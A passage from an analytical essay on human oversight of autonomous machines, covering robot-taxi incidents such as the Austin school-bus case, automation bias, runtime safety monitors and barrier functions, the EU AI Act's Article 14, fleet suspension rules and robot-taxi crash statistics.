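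The drone crew is a favourable example because its members know one another's tasks and want the same result. The people behind a learned controller may have much less in common. Somebody who labelled training pictures four years ago probably never heard of the hospital, so it is hard to say that she and the manager acted together. A responsibility shared by 300 people also may not lead any of them to act. Miller's proposal works best if it leads to a short list of people with definite duties.

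### Fewer injuries, but nobody to blame

Philosophers who study harm caused by algorithmic decisions have found that a pedestrian hit by a robot taxi is not quite a victim of bad luck, as she would be if a falling rock hit her, nor quite wronged by the taxi, as she would be by a reckless driver. The taxi has no duties to breach, but unlike the rock, it is there because people put it on the road.

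The walker may still get compensation, but she may lose a person to blame, to punish or to hear an apology from. That loss matters, but probably much less than her safety. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people a year, mostly through somebody's fault, and robot taxis would kill 20, with nobody at fault. It would be perverse to prefer the 100 deaths because someone can be blamed for most of them. The comparison is harder from the point of view of the 20, because a human driver might never have hit some of them.

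Algorithms may also have to meet a stricter standard than people do in the same situation, because control in advance gives people more time to think. A soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake may have terror as an excuse, but the engineers who set a weapon's targeting rules months earlier were not terrified or rushed.

### The remote agent in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, counts against the claim that a human in the loop guarantees moral control. The closing section of the Madrid paper suggests something close to this claim, which could be true even if moral control is also possible without a human in the loop.

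On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The NTSB's preliminary account, based on video, gives this sequence:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
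3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, on the Waymo car's side of the road.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

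The agent's position doesn't fit neatly into the usual scheme, because the agent neither approved each of the car's actions nor watched over the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote agents do not monitor the cars continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Formally, the software made the final decision, but in practice the agent's answer seems to have settled the matter, because the car had been waiting and drove on once it received the answer.

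*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports on his inquiry into seven companies that run self-driving vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene, and all claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from those workers. Markey's office thinks that what happened in Austin casts doubt on that claim. It does, at least for advice about a fact that the software cannot reliably determine, because software that could always detect a wrong answer would not need the advice.

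Markey's office also suggests that the agent may have had no US driving licence or may have received outdated pictures over a slow connection, but neither seems likely. Waymo's agents who need only a local licence work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo puts the typical delay between a car and its US centres at 0.15 seconds one way, and the bus stood long enough for several vehicles to pass. An unusually bad connection could still have contributed, as could a poor camera angle, a badly worded question or carelessness.

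Whatever the cause, the agent was asked about a fact. Texas law and Waymo's engineers had already settled the moral question of whether a car should wait while children get on a bus, and the car was doing the right thing. The agent's false belief then undid that decision, but nothing suggests that the agent thought the car should pass a bus that was picking up children. A person was involved at the decisive moment, but that person's moral judgement did not determine what the car did.

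If the other five vehicles that passed the bus had ordinary drivers, those people were fully in the loop. They had moral control and either used it badly or didn't pay attention. This is consistent with the Madrid paper, which doesn't claim that people will choose well, but it is a reason not to assume that a street becomes safer whenever a person makes the decision.

### When advice replaces judgement

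Just as a machine in Austin followed a person's bad advice, people can follow a machine's, and the Madrid paper's four temptations help explain why. For example, a nurse in a busy emergency department might see "low priority" next to a patient's name on a screen.

The label *simplifies* the case, so the nurse may not ask about anything it leaves out, such as how grey the man looks. Accepting it is *faster*, and eleven other people are waiting. Accepting it is also easier to *justify*, because if the man dies, she followed the system, but if she overrides it and somebody else dies, she will have to explain herself. The label carries the *authority* of the hospital that bought the program. The nurse makes the final decision, but the man may wait just as long as if the program had made it.

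Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output *automation bias*. It can lead people to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experience only partly protects against it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82% to just under 50%.

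These radiologists had the image in front of them, the training to read it and the freedom to disagree. They knew that no patient depended on their answer, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but they also had no queue of patients to rush them.

Wood thinks that a machine that gives advice can threaten human control more than one that acts autonomously. He calls a system *will-extending* if it helps a person do what she has decided to do, and *will-offloading* if she lets it decide for her. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows that she will soon be unable to control it, so she has to consider the targets, the bystanders and the limits beforehand. An analyst who receives a list of recommended targets starts with options the machine has already selected. If he approves one after another without thinking, he has no control over the strikes, even though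 each one needs his approval.

This reverses the Madrid paper's order, in which decision support is the least problematic class. The reversal arises partly because Wood compares a careful commander with a careless analyst. A careless commander could launch the weapon with its factory settings, and a careful analyst could study the pictures before opening the list. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep the use of a decision-support system from becoming will-offloading. His distinction is therefore more useful for describing how people use a machine than for ranking types of machine.

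The Madrid paper regards blind acceptance as the user's own failure to exercise judgement. That is fair to a nurse who has time and support, but less fair to one whose hospital gives her forty seconds per patient and demands a written reason for every override. The hospital has made real decisions so hard that most people will stop making them, and those who designed the procedure share the responsibility.

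### Blame for the person nearest the machine

People with little control over a system can still get most of the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, but that this protects the technology and the company at the operator's expense.

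After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She does not fully fit Elish's idea, because she could have stopped the car if she had watched the road. But Uber had also made mistakes, such as removing the second operator, and none led to a criminal conviction.

*In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments on how ordinary people assign blame for a machine's mistake. All 780 participants read about a hospital's triage program that wrongly gives a patient low priority, after which the patient dies. In the first experiment, the 260 participants blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or only stepped in when necessary, but far less if she was out of the loop. A nurse who only supervises may therefore get as much blame as one who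 approves every case, although she has less opportunity to catch the mistake.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the Delft account's tracking and tracing conditions. This clearly affected how much participants blamed the hospital's board and its IT staff, but it made no significant difference to how much they blamed the nurse. If participants had thought that a badly designed system excuses its operator, they would probably have blamed her less when the system failed the conditions. The result fits Elish's account well, although participants were judging a short invented story and a court would hear much more evidence.

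A company could exploit this pattern by adding a person who approves everything and understands little, which would give it somebody to blame without much more control. The remote agent in Austin could easily end up in this role, because the answer "No" is easy to point to as a mistake, while the decision to let one answer move the car is spread over many people and documents.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

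Moral control depends on whether somebody's moral judgement makes a predictable difference to what the machine does. This is possible without a human in the loop, unless moral control requires someone to judge the particular situation at hand, and the Madrid paper's own exception counts against that requirement. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee moral control, because that person may not judge anything or may judge on the basis of a false belief.

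A person in the loop helps maintain moral control if she can see something the machine has missed, has time to think about it, and can disagree without being punished. She is most valuable in situations that nobody foresaw, because control in advance is weakest there. But a learned controller may fail to alert her in those same situations.

Step 5 should therefore be narrower. Control that begins only after harm appears is not moral control if nobody could predict the machine's behaviour well enough to judge it beforehand. Suppose the hospital robot stops whenever anybody is on the floor, and engineers have tested this with people lying, kneeling and crawling in many corridors. The robot's manager then has a fair degree of moral control when the robot finds the patient who fainted, even if the manager is at home asleep. If nobody has tested it, a remote agent who looks after 43 robots and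 has a "Continue" button would add very little moral control.

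## Designing oversight for machines that act faster than people can

When a machine can injure someone before a person could react, people must decide in advance what it should do, and engineers must build that decision into a limit or an automatic check. A hospital robot, for example, stops for anybody on the floor because people decided beforehand that it should, and then tested it. People can still approve slower actions one by one and decide whether a fleet should keep running.

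Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes three policies from Amoroso and Tamburrini's work on weapons. Under *boxed autonomy*, a person confines the machine to certain conditions. Under *denied autonomy*, a person controls every critical event, and under *supervised autonomy*, people watch and step in when necessary. Supervised autonomy is the weakest policy for a fast machine, because the supervisor usually can't act in time. Boxed autonomy works at any speed, provided the person sets the right conditions.

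### Operating limits

A machine's operating limits are the places, speeds, weather and tasks that a company or regulator has approved it for. Engineers of self-driving cars call these limits the operational design domain.

A Waymo taxi in Santa Monica hit a girl after approaching at 17 miles an hour. With the brakes and 0.3-second delay assumed earlier, a controller stops in 6.4 metres from that speed and in 2.8 metres from 10 miles an hour. Driving at the lower speed adds 37 seconds to a trip along a 400-metre street. A person can weigh the longer trip against the shorter stopping distance months in advance, without understanding the controller.

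Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, object that engineers usually define these limits by what the machine can do, and then try to extend them. They propose a *moral* operational design domain, which also considers what the machine ought to do. Their example is a hammer, which can injure people but is meant for nails. Similarly, a taxi may be able to pass a school at normal speed at 8:30 in the morning, but parents and teachers may think it shouldn't. Under this proposal, their reasons help set the limit.

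Limits only work if a person or a system detects when the machine reaches them. This is easy for limits based on a map or a clock. A ban on driving in heavy rain is harder to enforce because the car has to detect the rain, which may start when the car is halfway across a bridge. The designers therefore need a plan for getting the car off the road.

Wood and Rebera add that people need some understanding of a system to limit it sensibly. Someone who knows a little about an opaque system can compensate by tightly restricting where and when it operates, but only when the alternatives are worse. They argue that anyone without this minimal understanding should not use the system.

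### Approval for slow or irreversible actions

Suppose a maintenance robot is about to cut a pipe in an old building. The pipe may carry water or gas, and nobody can undo the cut. But the robot can wait, so a person can spend ten minutes checking the building's plans before approving the cut.

This gives her real control only if she has information of her own and time to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who see a system's answer first tend to notice whatever agrees with it. One option it mentions is to show the answer only after the person has formed her own view. The engineer would first decide from the plans what the pipe carries, then see the robot's label. People tend to like a system less when it makes them think first, but that seems acceptable when the cut is irreversible.

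Approval stops working as a check when people have to give it too often. An engineer who has to approve 300 cuts a day will probably stop looking at the plans, so the designers have to choose which actions need her approval.

Sterz and colleagues describe one method for deciding when a person should step in. The program produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability, say 95%, of containing the correct one. If the set contains a single answer, the program goes ahead with it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, limiting people's choice to such a set made the combined decisions of person and program more accurate.

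With this method, the robot would ask about a pipe labelled "water or gas" but cut one labelled "water". A 95% guarantee allows the correct answer to be missing from the list up to one time in 20, so some pipes labelled only "water" may carry gas. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting parcels, because people can put a parcel back. Where pipes may carry gas, the engineer should approve every cut, even when the list has only one answer.

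### A check before every movement

People can't approve each movement of a robot that sends new commands several times a second. A runtime monitor can check each command instead, and change or block it before the robot carries it out.

In his review of silent failures, Or gives a strict rule for such a monitor. Let *c*(*a*, *s*) measure how far action *a* breaks a given limit if the world is in state *s*, so that zero or less means the robot respects the limit. The monitor then permits an action only if

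*the largest c(a, s), over all limits and all plausible states s, is zero or less*

Every limit must hold in every state of the world that is plausible given the robot's information, not just in the most likely one.

Or illustrates this with the warehouse robot whose log appeared in an earlier section. He is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. His paper is a literature review, and the example does not test the idea.

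With the same delay and brakes as before and the 0.2-metre margin, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. Suppose its map shows 2.0 metres of free aisle, but something blocks the view, so the sensors can vouch for only 0.8 metres. The monitor has to consider both possibilities:

- *if the map is right: c = 0.95 − 2.0 = −1.05*
- *if the aisle is free only as far as the sensors can confirm: c = 0.95 − 0.8 = +0.15*

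The larger number is above zero, so the monitor blocks the move. Only a check on the quality of the robot's information catches the problem. Checks on the instruction or the motors would have let the move through, because "move to the target pallet" is harmless and the motors can easily produce the speed.

Instead of stopping the robot, the monitor can modify the action, switch to a backup plan or refer the decision to a person. At 1.0 metres per second the robot needs only 0.76 metres, so the monitor could permit the move at that speed. As the robot advances, the confirmed distance shrinks and the permitted speed falls, until the robot can see past the obstruction.

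People make a moral judgement in this calculation when they decide what counts as "plausible". If the monitor allows only for objects that stand still, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear space. But a worker might walk out from behind a stack of boxes. At 1.4 metres per second, she would cover 1.4 metres towards the robot in the one second it takes to stop, so allowing for her raises the distance to 2.35 metres. If the monitor also has to allow for somebody running, the robot may hardly move in a crowded warehouse. No calculation can determine how much delay a warehouse should accept to protect a worker who probably isn't there, so people have to decide that and the monitor can only apply their decision.

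A monitor of this kind fails when the true state is not in the set of plausible states, for instance because nobody imagined a transparent plastic sheet across the aisle. It also fails if nobody wrote down the limit that matters. Wood and Rebera compare safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that one slice covers the gaps in another. If the monitor and the controller rely on the same faulty camera, they have a hole in the same place, and the monitor can miss the same hazard as the controller.

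### Control barrier functions

Engineers often build such a check from a control barrier function. This function, *h*, gives a number for every state of the machine, positive where the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The check permits only commands that satisfy

*rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h*

where γ (gamma) is a constant the engineers choose. For example, let *h* be the free distance ahead in metres and γ be 1 per second. Two metres from an obstacle, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre it may approach at half a metre per second, and at zero distance it may not approach at all. If the learned controller proposes a faster approach, the filter replaces its command with the closest one that satisfies the rule. The filter never looks inside the controller, so it works even if step 1 is true.

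Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added such a filter to π0.5, the robot model from the soup experiments. Using a map from depth cameras, the filter keeps the whole arm and any object it is holding out of occupied space. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that tests collision avoidance, π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of attempts without the filter and 91.2% with it. The model also completed more tasks with the filter, and it didn't need retraining.

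This is a large improvement, but collisions still occurred in 8.8% of attempts. The mathematical guarantee applies only if the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is and the motors closely follow the commanded speeds.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, warns that many such guarantees assume what they are supposed to prove. Engineers write down a plausible function *h* without checking that the machine can always obey the resulting rule with its actual brakes. Kim calls such an unchecked function a *candidate*.

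If γ is 3 per second, the rule permits the warehouse robot to travel at 1.2 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres from an obstacle. But even without any delay, the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the obstacle despite obeying the rule all the way. With γ at 1, the guarantee holds as long as the robot's top speed stays below 1.6 metres per second, because the rule then never requires more braking than the robot has. However, a lower γ makes the robot slow down farther from obstacles, and it may become too slow to be useful.

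Kim adds that many demonstrations use robots that are easy to keep safe. If engineers can assume that an arm stops the moment they command zero speed, it can stay safe by standing still, at least if nothing moves towards it. Wilkinson and colleagues model their arm this way, which is reasonable for a slow arm but would not be for a car. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well a similar filter would work in traffic.

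Results from small trials also need caution. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot completed all ten obstacle courses with a barrier filter, while the best planner without one completed seven, a difference that could easily be luck. The value of *h* sometimes dropped slightly below zero, where the guarantee no longer applied, and extra padding around the obstacles prevented a collision. The filter itself learned from artificial warehouse data, so people may find it as hard to follow as the controller it checks.

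### What an overseer needs

A monitor can only apply decisions that people have already made. Somebody still has to handle the cases it refers to them and notice when the limits are wrong. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it.
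- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer only what the paper calls a "pseudo-option". The remote agent in Austin had causal power, since the car drove on after the agent answered, but apparently lacked epistemic access, because the answer was wrong. Self-control can fail through no fault of the person. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, the oversight becomes ineffective. The remedy is then to redesign the job with more variety and shorter shifts, because telling people to concentrate won't help for long.

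Sterz and colleagues regard anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control as morally responsible. This helps protect operators, since a company can't fairly blame an overseer if it gave her no time to look. But these conditions would also excuse an overseer who turns up drunk, which seems too generous.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports a related effect in an experiment on a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Feeling responsible isn't the same as being responsible, but an overseer who thinks her decisions make no difference is unlikely to prepare for them carefully.

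Besides the moral operating limits, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a system to have three more properties. People and machine should represent the situation in compatible ways, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority, and the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to people who know they are morally responsible.

In the warehouse, compatible representations would mean that a supervisor's screen shows the hidden part of the aisle as unknown, which is how the monitor treats it, and not as free. Matching responsibility to authority would mean that the supervisor doesn't take the blame for a 0.2-metre margin she can't change. The explicit link would be an engineer who approves the margin and knows she will have to defend it if somebody gets hurt.

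The researchers developed these properties by combining ideas from several disciplines and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software. They did not test whether systems with these properties cause less harm. The properties are still useful as questions for a design meeting, partly because a company can answer them before an accident.

### Trained judgement

Wood and Rebera doubt that designers can write down everything that matters. They want people with practical judgement to decide whether, when and within what limits to use an opaque system. People acquire this judgement through experience. An operator would learn to recognise when a system is near the edge of what it can do, much as an animal handler learns to read small signs that her animal is nervous.

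People can learn part of this through direct training. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised with a system's errors became better at spotting them. A company could show its remote agents a hundred recorded cases, including twenty in which the car misread the scene, and then tell them which of the misreadings they missed.

A dog handler keeps the same dog for years, but a company may retrain its controller every month. If the new version fails in different ways, the operator's intuition may mislead her. She would then need to practice with each new version before returning to live work.

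Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a finite resource. A tired commander makes worse decisions, so she should save her judgement for the decisions that need it most. In their view, she should hand a task to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement and has no better alternative, such as a simpler program or a capable subordinate. If she hands tasks over and still has more than a little capacity for judgement left at the end of the day, she handed them over unnecessarily.

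This last test goes too far. Somebody who plans to finish the day exhausted will have no energy left for an emergency late in the day. Tired people may also misjudge how tired they are. Wood and Rebera partly deal with this by letting superiors take the decision away from someone unfit to make it, but the superior has to notice that the person is unfit. A fixed limit on shift length is cruder but probably more reliable.

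Training can't make people much faster either. With fast machines, it helps most before they start, when an experienced person decides that a robot isn't ready for a particular ward.

### How many remote agents

Remote assistance gives people more time if the machine can stop and wait for an answer. The number of people available then matters. Waymo's figures for February 2026 come to one agent for every 43 cars, but this average is a poor guide to a bad day, when many cars may need help at once.

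Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question, and each answer takes two minutes. If the questions arrive evenly over an hour, they keep about 33 of Waymo's 70 agents busy, but if they all arrive together, the last car waits almost half an hour for its answer.

Many autonomous cars can get into trouble at the same time. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but not for someone waiting for an ambulance.

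A company could limit its fleet to the number of cars its agents can handle in the worst plausible hour. Most agents would then have little to do on ordinary days, which would be expensive, and boredom would make them worse at oversight. A cheaper solution is to reduce how often cars need an answer, for example by having them clear an intersection before they stop to ask. This only works if they can do so safely when the traffic lights are out.

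Having more agents also doesn't help if their answers are wrong. In Austin, Waymo could have required a second agent to agree before the car passed a stationary school bus. The car was already waiting, so asking for a second opinion would have delayed some people briefly. Two agents looking at the same bad picture may make the same mistake, so the second should see a different camera view if there is one.

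Delays between car and agent matter too. School Bus Fleet reports that they varied widely among the companies in Senator Markey's inquiry, and that each company sets its own threshold for a dangerous delay. Half a second hardly matters for a waiting car, but it could make the difference in whether someone gets hurt if an agent could steer or brake directly.

### When to suspend a fleet

Waymo decided for itself that its cars should keep driving near school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks what criteria a company should use for such a decision and whether outsiders should have a say. He points out that Waymo had options short of a full suspension, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid places where buses stop.

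He suggests that regulators consider a points system like the one for human drivers. Repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating, either entirely or in certain situations. The main advantage of this system is that people choose the threshold before they know which company it will hurt and how much money a suspension will cost.

A workable rule might be to keep the fleet away from a situation after two confirmed violations of the same kind, until an outside engineer has tested the fix. For violations involving school buses, this could mean that the taxis don't drive near schools for two hours on each of 180 school days, about 4% of the hours in a year. The taxis would lose some of their busiest hours but could still drive for the rest of the day.

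One of Koopman's readers objects that a fleet may be worse than people in a few rare situations and still save many lives overall. If the company suspends the whole fleet, its passengers may instead ride with human drivers, who crash more often. This is a good argument against stopping every car for every fault, but a much weaker one against a narrow suspension, which leaves most of the benefit in place.

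The threshold also has to account for fleet size. A company with 3,000 cars can reach two violations sooner than one with 30, even if its cars drive more carefully. Regulators could count violations per million miles, but then a large fleet could illegally pass many school buses before reaching the limit. A sensible rule would probably combine a rate with a fixed limit on the most dangerous violations.

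Koopman thinks most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. A rule that relies on reports therefore affects companies mainly where someone is checking for violations. If it relies on the company's own reports, it may penalize companies that monitor carefully. Schools and cities need their own ways to detect violations, and a company that hides a violation should face a larger penalty than one that reports it.

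### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as of July 27, 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

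- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output,
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities correspond fairly well to causal power and epistemic access. The article covers little about whether the overseer is rested or wants to do the job. It also doesn't explicitly require her to be able to act before the harm occurs, although a court might read this into the word "effectively". For certain systems that identify people by biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

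Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

The same regulation removed machinery from the article's direct scope. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. This change also affects the Act's logging duty, which belongs to the same group of requirements. Lawmakers had already left cars and aircraft to separate safety laws, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here, though it can still cover a surgical robot that counts as a medical device.

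Another exception may last for years. A company that has put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It will matter a great deal whether retraining a robot's controller counts as a significant change, because a retrained robot may move quite differently even though its hardware hasn't changed.

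### Matching oversight to the danger

The table matches forms of oversight to an action's time to harm and whether that harm is reversible. *Time to harm* runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the injury or damage. Harm is reversible if people can undo it or fully make up for it. A machine that can't safely stop and wait belongs in the top row during its dangerous phases, however slowly the danger develops. The measures for irreversible harm are meant to be used together, because any one of them can fail.

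| Time to harm | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few seconds | A runtime monitor checks each movement, and staff review samples afterwards. *A sorting robot drops a parcel.* | People set operating limits in advance, a runtime monitor with its own sensors enforces them, and preset criteria suspend the fleet. *A robot taxi passes a school.* |
| Minutes | The machine stops and asks one trained person. *A delivery robot finds its corridor blocked.* | The machine waits in a safe state until two people with separate information agree. *A taxi waits behind a school bus.* |
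| Hours or longer | An independent alarm calls a person, who corrects the machine. *A heating controller lets an office get too cold.* | A person approves the action beforehand, after forming her own view. *A robot is due to cut an old pipe tomorrow.* |

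## Which tasks may be left to a machine with no human in the loop

Step 6 keeps fully autonomous machines away from tasks that could end in catastrophe. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues also give a stricter version, in which people can trust such a machine with a task only if they expect no fatal consequences. This rule could mean at least three things:

- Nobody can die.
- Fewer people die than if humans did the task.
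- No single failure can kill many people.

A robot vacuum cleaner passes the test under any of these interpretations. A robot taxi is a harder case, and for a weapon, the number of deaths may not be the right test at all.

### If no death may be possible

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour can kill a pedestrian whether a person or a machine is steering it, so a robot taxi fails the strictest version of the rule. People have died in crashes involving driverless cars, the first in San Francisco in January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when an SUV ran into them at high speed, killing one person and injuring five.

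In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle. The motorcyclist died. The Waymo was apparently not at fault, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, when a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

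No engineer can build a taxi that other drivers never hit. The rule could exclude deaths that the taxi did not cause, but a moving taxi can still cause a death.

The more serious problem is that the strict rule ignores how people would travel without robot taxis. If a city bans them, most of their passengers will probably ride with human drivers instead. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement. If robot taxis kill fewer people than that, the ban leads to more deaths. The strict rule works better where engineers can make a machine harmless at little cost, as with a robot that carries towels around a hospital and doesn't need to be heavy or fast enough to seriously injure anyone.

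### Crash rates of robot taxis and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies had to report even a scraped bumper, while people often don't report such minor damage to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

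The researchers counted 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. They judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

The two comparisons use different methods, and both favour the taxis by a wide margin. But they aren't fully independent, because the IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

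The comparisons also use very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be busy and dangerous, while the IIHS used the whole urban area. This weighting is reasonable, but it makes the "82% fewer" figure depend heavily on a model of where people crash.

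Statistics on the types of crash can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, and points out that a type's share can fall simply because its rate fell more than the total rate did. A type's share can also rise while its rate falls. Waymo's taxis have 48% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than the human baseline. These crashes still make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the baseline, because crashes at intersections fell by 96%.

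Several things are missing from the comparisons:

- Both exclude motorways, and Waymo's cities have hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis use only urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand.
- In 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS counted, the taxi was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving.
- The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers.
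- Small groups of crashes say little. The IIHS found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists for Waymo than for people, based on three crashes. Waymo's longer record has 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that explains little of their lower rate of injury claims. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, their rate was 92% below that of all human-driven cars and 90% below that of recent human-driven models.

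Drunk drivers matter more to the argument. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. Teoh and colleagues similarly distinguish how people drive from how well they could drive, and say that crashing less often than people doesn't make a taxi "safe". A city deciding whether to allow robot taxis next year should mostly compare them with how people actually drive, because the taxis would replace those drivers. An engineer deciding whether the taxis are careful enough near schools should use a stricter standard.

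A driverless taxi that is safer than a human driver can still increase the total number of crashes if it adds traffic. If it crashes one fifth as often per mile, it reduces the total only when it drives fewer than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces. If its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, it replaces almost no driving, and its crashes add to the total.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

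The question in the rule concerns deaths, and none of these figures can be used to answer it. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result.

To see how many miles would be enough, suppose a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such luck only 5% of the time:

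*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0 and r = 3/n*

With no deaths in *n* miles, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we need

*n = 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles*

without a single death. Showing that it is at most half as deadly takes 500 million. The year chosen for comparison matters too. The American rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, which would change the requirement from 270 million miles to about 219 million.

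Waymo's taxis have now driven more than 250 million miles and have been involved in fatal crashes. The deaths in San Francisco and Tempe should count even though the taxis weren't at fault, because the human figure of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles also includes deaths in which a driver was blameless. A fair comparison counts every fatal crash a vehicle is involved in. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.2 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver.

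At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the study. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of avoiding any, so Waymo's record of no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024 was very little evidence of how deadly its cars are.

Human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe were Waymo's only fatal ones up to June 2026, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a 6% chance of having two or fewer. This narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The result is encouraging, but much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

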